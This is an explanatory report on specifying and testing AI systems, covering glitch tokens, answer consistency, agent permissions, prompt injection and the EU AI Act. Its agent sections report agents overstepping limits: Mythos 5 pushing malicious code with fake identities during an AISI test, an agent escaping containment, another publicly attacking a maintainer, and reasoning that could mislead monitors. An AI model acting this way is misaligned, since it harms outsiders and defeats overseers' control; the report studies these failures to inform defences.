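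The designers did not intend the model to receive glitch tokens, which it has not learned, but users can type one by accident. These tokens are easier to find than other unintended inputs because a vocabulary has at most a few hundred thousand entries. Developers can test each entry, although they cannot test every combination.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *GlitchPatch* that GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 still have glitch tokens, citing posts by users as evidence. The evidence for GPT-6 is a bug report about ChatGPT repeating itself endlessly, a problem that could have another cause.

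Their evidence for open models is stronger, because they tested the whole vocabulary of each of ten models. The models failed at least one of three tasks on between 12% and 20% of tokens: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. A model may use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, so this test is much easier to fail than Land and Bartolo's, and the figures do not mean that the problem has grown since 2024. In one example, a model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when the user left out the space.

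Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens without changing the model. Their software replaces each one with smaller tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85% of the failures and left all the normal tokens unchanged. When they inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them before the repair and 6.1% after it, although the wording was identical. Developers have to work out the replacements again for each new model version.

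### Consistency across repeats and close variants

Most tests also leave out small changes to a question the model has already answered correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, uses 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a group, four for each question.

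| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly at random, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it usually failed the same questions on every try. Testers therefore learn little about this model by repeating a question and more by changing it slightly.

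The other models answered the same question less consistently, but close variants mattered for them too. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failures had them on only one of the four versions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. A tester who tried only one of those three would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

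About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. More reasoning helped much less with images than with symbols and text. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its 16-try score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. They also do not show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody measured whether they would be right 16 times in a row. All the questions were single messages, so the results do not include the extra variation that Laban and colleagues found in conversations.

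### Real use in place of a specification

Developers can argue that they do not need to list a chatbot's inputs in advance if they study what people send it. Microsoft took roughly this view of Bing and wrote that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". Within days, Microsoft learned from its preview that Bing had a fault in long chats, that people used it for entertainment and how long a typical session lasted. Once a chatbot has users, its developer can also draw test cases at random from their conversations.

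OpenAI's production evaluations use past conversations in this way to look for unwanted behaviour before a new model's release. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes a similar independent test of 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model receives a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for faults such as flattery. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on opening messages but eleventh in continued conversations, mainly because it flattered users and spoke as if it were human far more often in those conversations.

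Overall, the 15 models given both tests broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages. Part of this increase arises because each check on a conversation covers several replies, which gives a model more chances to fail.

This method doesn't test whether a model can recover from its own early mistakes, which Laban and colleagues' models struggled to do. The earlier replies in a recorded conversation come from whichever model the user was talking to at the time, and the new model continues from those. Microsoft's simulated conversations avoided this problem because a program played the user and responded to whatever Bing wrote. But the program followed templates written by experts, so it could only explore harms the experts had thought of.

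Tests drawn from past use also lag behind new uses. When a model gains an ability, people start asking for things that earlier users had no reason to try, so past conversations contain no examples of these requests. Statistical forecasts of rare behaviour have the same limitation.

In 2026, OpenAI described a case involving an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use, and that developers should therefore combine tests with a limited release that they can stop. The small release limited the consequences, but the new tests were written only after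 the unwanted behaviour had occurred.

Usage data also cannot determine what a chatbot should be for. Microsoft's records showed that people chatted with Bing for entertainment, but the company still had to decide whether to support, tolerate or discourage this use. For example, a two-hour chat is a fault in a search tool but perhaps a success in a companion chatbot. Developers have to make this decision before they can score the conversations they have collected, because it determines which replies count as failures.

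A product's limits also affect what data it produces. While Bing stopped every session after five turns, its new records contained no conversations longer than that, however many people used it. To find out whether an improved model could handle ten turns, Microsoft had to simulate longer chats or let some users have them.

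## AI agents: limits on what a system may reach and change

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools, which are programs that a language model can run by writing a command in the right format. An agent that misreads an invoice may enter the wrong amount in the accounts or pay it, whereas a chatbot would only display the amount on a screen, where somebody may notice the error.

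A specification that lists only what an agent returns leaves out most of what can go wrong. Designers also have to state what the agent may reach and change, which means specifying its tools, its credentials (logins and the rights attached to them), the networks it can connect to, whose property it may touch and when it must stop.

### An agent that files invoices

Suppose a plumbing firm wants an agent to file its suppliers' invoices. The instruction "File the invoices that arrive by email" doesn't specify what the agent may reach or change. The table compares what the agent could do if it used the office manager's login with what it could do under a narrower specification.

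| | With the manager's login | With a narrow specification |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Everything on the manager's computer, including the web browser | Read a message, save a file, create a draft entry in the accounts |
| Credentials | The manager's, with the right to pay and delete | The agent's own account, which can do neither |
| Networks | The whole internet | The firm's mail server and accounting service |
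| Property | Anything the manager can open, including accounts on suppliers' websites | The invoice folder and the draft entries |
| Stopping | When the model judges that it has finished | When no messages are left, after two failed attempts at an invoice, or when a person stops it |

If an invoice is missing, the narrow agent can only report it. The other agent could log in to the supplier's website to fetch the invoice, reset the password if the login fails, or write to the supplier in the manager's name. A helpful employee might do any of these things, but nobody at the firm considered them when writing the instruction.

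Each extra tool brings in new inputs. The model's next input includes whatever the agent reads on the supplier's website and the results of the agent's own actions. If the agent misreads a supplier's name and creates a second entry, it will find both entries in the accounts the next day and may split the invoices between them. The outputs of collision avoidance networks also affect their later inputs, but those inputs are seven numbers that stay within known ranges. An agent with a web browser can receive anything published online, so the firm can limit the agent's inputs only by limiting its tools.

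Even the narrow agent, with three tools and 20 steps, can make 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different sequences of tool calls, before counting what goes into each call. Mistakes also accumulate. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 20 would be right only about 82% of the time. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, such as an error in a draft entry, but they can't take back an email that has already gone out.

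An agent that keeps a memory also changes between testing and later use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such an agent is a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the firm's instructions, the supplier's email and the results from tools as one sequence of tokens, and has to infer from the text which parts to obey. An ordinary accounting program, by contrast, stores the text of an invoice in a field and never runs it as a command. If an invoice includes the sentence "Our bank details have changed, please update your records", the agent may treat it as an instruction, whether the supplier or a fraudster wrote it. Planting such text is called prompt injection.

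The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a form. Programmers can prevent the older attack by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately. The centre warns that current language models enforce no such separation within a prompt, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by training a model to ignore instructions in documents. The centre also advises them to add ordinary safeguards outside the model to limit what it can do if an attack succeeds.

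An unintended sentence can give an agent a different task, whereas the digit reader will still only read digits, even if an unintended image makes it return a wrong one.

### Stated and enforced boundaries

A stated boundary is an instruction in the model's input, such as "do not pay invoices", which the model can misinterpret or fail to follow. An enforced boundary is a restriction outside the model, such as an account without the right to make payments or a firewall that blocks connections to the bank. The model can get past an enforced boundary only if someone has set it up wrongly or left a gap.

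Stated boundaries can also be false. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The false statement was probably worse than saying nothing, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

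In a separate case, by contrast, OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, according to a Scientific American interview with Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre. Martin thought the cases shared one failure, which was that nobody was monitoring the agents. The European Commission has reportedly questioned both companies about how they contain their tests.

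### The July 2026 test

Martin's comparison also included a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had deliberately switched on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve cybersecurity challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated computer network.

AISI specified the goal, the simulated network and the isolated machines on which the agents ran. It turned off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It did not instruct them to use the internet only for that purpose or to leave outsiders alone. AISI explains that models with alignment training had not clearly needed such instructions. Some task descriptions also contained an error that led the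 agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the intended scope.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which acted outside the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The code was rejected, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

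The behaviour began on July 25 and ended on July 28, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the test itself had no monitoring.

None of the agents tried to break out of the isolated machines. AISI had also intended a narrower limit on what they did with the internet, but had not written it down or enforced it. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A more capable agent can do more with the same permissions, so a boundary can become too loose without anyone changing it.

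Open access also connected runs that should have been separate. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Statistical bounds such as the rule of three assume independent tests, and these runs were no longer independent.

### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested at AISI whether more information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's earlier work with a summary to keep the model's input from growing too long. The researchers edited that summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

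The researchers made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and cause harm. When it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

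The explicit prohibition worked far better than the evidence, so AISI's decision to omit such instructions probably mattered. But 3 in 25 is a poor record for a boundary, and with so few samples the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. A rule might also work better in the agent's original instructions, where operators would normally put it, than in a summary.

Anthropic's own replays suggest that a model is easier to deter before an attack than to stop during one. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays. The rate fell to 13% when researchers inserted notes about the risk to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of cases. Telling it that the developers were real and the approach was wrong raised this to 5%. A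 person who needs to stop an agent partway through a task should therefore be able to cut off its access without relying on a message to the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main kind of reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not try.

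| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

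GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might have attacked if doing so had been easier. Scores near zero are also hard to interpret for the newer Claude models, because they recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

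Monitoring can also fail here. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident of this kind, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A firewall that blocks a website works regardless of the model's reasoning about that website. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

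### Proposals for written limits

In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these practices cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave in the field.

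The researchers think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. One would apply only within a bounded "mission envelope", comparable to an operational design domain for a car. Others would be based on constraints that software enforces while the agent runs, or on measurements of how much its behaviour varies between runs. An envelope that exists only in words would be a stated boundary and would have little effect without those enforced constraints.

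Richard and colleagues also want approvals to have expiry conditions and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. For instance, the plumbing firm could have its approval lapse when the developer replaces the underlying model, and put the office manager in charge of renewing it.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct says that a model that reaches a limit must fail the task rather than work around the rules, and must accept being shut down. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Failing the task would be an agent's form of abstention. In AISI's test, the right output from an agent that had run out of permitted options was a report that it had not found the data.

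Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence of how well models will follow it. The rule also depends on other rules. AISI's agents had no instructions about what to do on the internet, so a model that looked only for explicit prohibitions could have attacked the project without working around any.

When several agents share a task, the specification should also state who is responsible for safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied software and consulting tasks on which teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats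 and mutual criticism did not. If the plumbing firm used one agent to read invoices and another to pay them, each might leave the other to check the bank details.

### What narrow permissions cost

People use agents partly because agents find solutions that nobody planned. If the firm has to list every permitted action, it may be better off with an ordinary program. The narrow agent cannot fetch a missing invoice, so someone has to deal with each one it reports. Requests for approval also take time, and Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present does not guarantee real oversight.

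*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any outside documents. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details such as names and amounts from the documents. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each action against a security policy. A sentence in an invoice could still supply a false bank account number, but it could not add a new step, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger.

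CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard set with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system, a modest loss for a strong restriction. The loss is likely to be larger when each step depends on what the agent has just read, such as when it follows up a complaint through a long email exchange.

AISI's experience also suggests that a restricted agent can remain useful. AISI had given agents open internet access to make its tests realistic, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By October 1, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could then resume most of its evaluation activity. However, agents may score lower under these restrictions than they would with open access.

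How much useful work an agent can still do also depends on which permissions the owner removes. The plumbing firm could reserve payments and deletions for staff but let its agent read every invoice and draft any number of entries, because a person can correct a draft. The agent would still do most of the tedious work.

Other permissions are harder to divide into acceptable and harmful uses. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. An agent that contributes to public software may well need to post text, and a list of permissions can allow or forbid posting but cannot allow fair replies while forbidding attacks. The agent's owner would have to review each post or rely on the model's training.

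## The EU AI Act: rules built on an intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and regulates AI systems largely according to what they are for. A language model that answers questions about gardening carries few legal duties, but the same model sold as a tool for sorting job applicants falls under the strictest rules short of a ban. Most of these rules apply to the provider, the company that develops a system (or has someone develop it) and releases it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is called a deployer. US regulators also start from the stated use when they regulate medical devices, but the Act applies this approach far beyond medicine.

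### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

*Article 3* of the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific setting and conditions of use. Providers specify this use in the instructions, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. If the manual limits a digit reader to postal codes but a sales brochure recommends it for cheques, reading cheques is probably part of its intended purpose.

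Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It does not require bad intent. A clinic that submitted a child's photographs to eye-screening software designed for adults would be misusing the software in this sense, even if the staff had just not read the instructions.

The definition does not specify how likely a misuse must be before a provider has to foresee it. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the phrase using established principles of risk regulation, such as precaution and proportionality, but a provider would still have to judge each case.

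### How the purpose determines the risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become "high-risk". The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. Diagnostic software such as the eye-screening system would normally qualify this way. The second applies if the system's intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The employment entry covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

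According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, under the draft guidelines, having a person make the final decision does not change a system's class, because human involvement cannot change its purpose or area of use. A provider can still argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. But this exception never applies to systems that profile people, and software that scores applicants on their likely performance would almost certainly be profiling them.

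### What a high-risk provider must write down

The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, with the contents listed in *Annex IV*, and instructions for deployers, with the contents listed in *Article 13*. Both lists correspond closely to the parts of a specification.

| Part | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Specifications of the input data, as appropriate; origin and main characteristics of the training data, where relevant | Specifications of the input data, when appropriate |
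| Outputs | The expected output and its quality | How to interpret and use the output, where applicable |
| Boundary | Outside hardware and software that the system interacts with, including other AI systems | Human oversight measures; hardware the system needs |
| Function | The intended purpose; what the system is designed to optimise | The intended purpose |
| Limits | Overall accuracy and accuracy for particular groups; foreseeable unintended outcomes | Tested accuracy; circumstances that may reduce it; risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse |

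These requirements go well beyond the voluntary model cards that many developers publish, which often leave out a system's limits. But the entries on input data apply only where "appropriate", and neither list explicitly includes the inputs the system should refuse. A provider could describe the format of a CV in detail without deciding what the system should do if someone uploads a school report.

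The provider also has to manage risks throughout the system's life. Under *Article 9*, it must identify the risks of intended use, estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update its assessment with data gathered after release. The article is less clear about which risks the provider must then act on. One paragraph requires measures against the risks identified for intended use, while a later one also covers risks "identified and evaluated" in the wider process. A provider that relied on the earlier paragraph to ignore misuse might breach the Act.

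Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act doesn't specify these thresholds, so providers choose their own, at least until technical standards offer some. For instance, a company might decide that changing only the name on a CV may alter its score in at most one case in 1,000. By the rule of three, it would need to test about 3,000 randomly chosen CVs without a failure to support that limit with 95% confidence.

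### Models without a single purpose

Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the first draft of the Act did not include general-purpose models. Legislators added separate rules for them after generative AI spread. The Act defines these models by what they can do. They must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

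The developer must document the model for the authorities and give a similar description to companies that want to build on it. Both cover the tasks the model is meant to perform, the types of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, and the format of its inputs and outputs. The authorities can also ask for details of training, computing power and energy use. The developer must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements unless they carry systemic risk.

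These documents describe the inputs a model accepts better than the inputs it is meant for. "Text of up to 200,000 tokens" fully specifies the format, but it allows anything a person might write. The developer also does not have to give an accuracy figure for each use, whereas the provider of a high-risk system must give one for the system's stated purpose.

The Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, which is risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through products built on the models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties depend on a model's capabilities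 and reach, so they apply even if no one has specified a use for it.

### The 2025 Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its standard documentation form has a field for intended uses, where developers can describe either the uses they intend, such as translation or programming help, or the uses they restrict or prohibit. The second option is easier for a general-purpose model, but it leaves all other uses undescribed.

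The Code asks for more information about models with systemic risk. Developers have to consider at least four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they work out scenarios of how harm could occur. They also report the model's past and expected uses to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. Tests should include the kinds of tools the model is likely to have in real products. This brings part of the context of use back into the assessment, although the developer still has to predict what other companies will build.

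*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the Code's legal effect as limited. Following the Code does not automatically count as proof of compliance, but developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### From general chat to screening applicants

Suppose a developer trains a language model and offers it to the public as a chat assistant. The developer's website recommends the assistant for writing, study and travel plans, and its terms do not mention hiring. A software firm then builds a product on the same model that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and sells it to employers under the firm's own name.

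| Company | Legal role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; more if the model has systemic risk |
| Developer, for the chat assistant | Provider of an AI system that is not high-risk | Making clear to users that they are talking to an AI system |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, testing, documentation, instructions, registration |
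| Employer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the instructions, human oversight, suitable input data where it controls them |

The software firm becomes the provider whichever way it builds the product. If it connects the model to its own software, it has developed a new system whose intended purpose is on the Annex III list from the start. If it takes the finished chat assistant and sells it for screening, it takes on the provider's duties under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which applies to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk.

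The developer then stops being the provider of that specific system but normally has to help the firm by supplying technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". This is one of the few places where the law requires one company to tell another how its system fails. The Omnibus added this list in July 2026.

Retraining the model on a few thousand old applications would not normally make the firm the provider of the general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's test, which is whether the modification used at least about a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the firm would need more than 3 × 10²⁴, far more than a few thousand CVs require.

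The firm's specification could limit the product to CVs in English for office jobs and require it to return "cannot assess" for anything else. Its list of foreseeable misuse should include a recruiter who rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications, and a manager who uses the scores to decide on promotions. Applicants could also hide instructions to the model in their CVs, a form of prompt injection. The firm checks its own compliance for employment systems, so no outside body has to review the specification or the misuse list before the product goes on sale.

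### Delayed rules and new powers

The firm's high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
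| High-risk products and safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The rule on changing a system's purpose is in the postponed part of the Act, so it too will start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The software firm therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027. If the developer later replaced the underlying model, the firm would have to work out whether this significantly changed the design of its own product.

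The Commission can now demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. In the example, it would supervise the chat assistant, and a national authority would supervise the screening product.

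The Commission also hasn't finished its guidelines on classification. It published a draft on May 19, 2026, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Inquiries into agents that left their tests

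Soon after gaining its new powers, the Commission faced incidents that involved no product or customer. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent that had left its test environment broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

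Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore made no finding against either company.

The companies' strongest defence may be the Act's exemption for research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work before release. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act therefore does not cover the tests.

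People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because the duty to assess systemic risks includes risks from a model's development. The exemption covers only activity before release, so it would be weaker for any model already on sale when the company tested it.

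Article 2 also keeps "testing in real-world conditions" outside the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which a company runs to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents' accidental escape from a simulation fits this definition badly, even though they reached real computers, so the provision probably doesn't help the Commission much.

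The dispute shows a weakness in attaching duties to a product's release, because an agent can damage someone else's computers before its developer has sold it or decided what it is for. Extending the Act to every experiment would burden a lot of harmless research, but the case for an exemption is much weaker when an experiment can affect people outside the laboratory.

### Narrow purposes and broad systems

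Critics object that a provider can avoid duties by describing its system narrowly. The chat developer could forbid hiring decisions in its terms while knowing that some employers will ignore the ban. Under the amended Article 25, a developer that clearly rules out high-risk uses also has no duty to help a company that later uses the system for one. That company would then have to document a system whose failures the developer knows much better.

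The Commission's draft guidelines try to prevent the most obvious way of evading the high-risk rules. If a provider presents a system as suitable for many contexts, its intended purpose includes any high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* adds that a disclaimer is not enough if the marketing effectively promotes the excluded use. Providers must also describe the purpose consistently in all their materials, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*. These rules would catch a provider that prohibits use for hiring in its terms but shows a recruiter in its advertisements. They would be less effective against a provider that never mentions hiring and lets customers discover the use themselves.

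Some of the Act's rules don't depend only on the purpose the provider states. A component whose failure would endanger health or safety counts as a safety component even if its provider describes it as a convenience. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned certain AI systems that can make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies if this is the system's purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

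The same test would work poorly for hiring. Almost any capable language model can rank CVs, so a rule based on foreseeable outcomes could classify every general chat assistant as a high-risk recruitment system. Developers would then need accuracy figures for jobs and applicants they know nothing about. Relying on the stated purpose avoids this but shifts much of the responsibility to whoever puts the model to a new use.

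A company may become a provider without realising it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but an employee at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of the software firm in the earlier example. A lawyer quoted in the article calls these provisions potentially a "massive time bomb". It is debatable whether one employee's misuse means the company has changed the system's purpose, but an employer that made such use routine would have a weaker defence.

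The rules can also impose duties on companies that never meant to work in a high-risk area. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European think tank, warns that these companies may have to help a customer comply after the customer changes a system, and calls for clearer limits on that duty. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on how companies along the supply chain should divide their responsibilities and on which modifications count as substantial.
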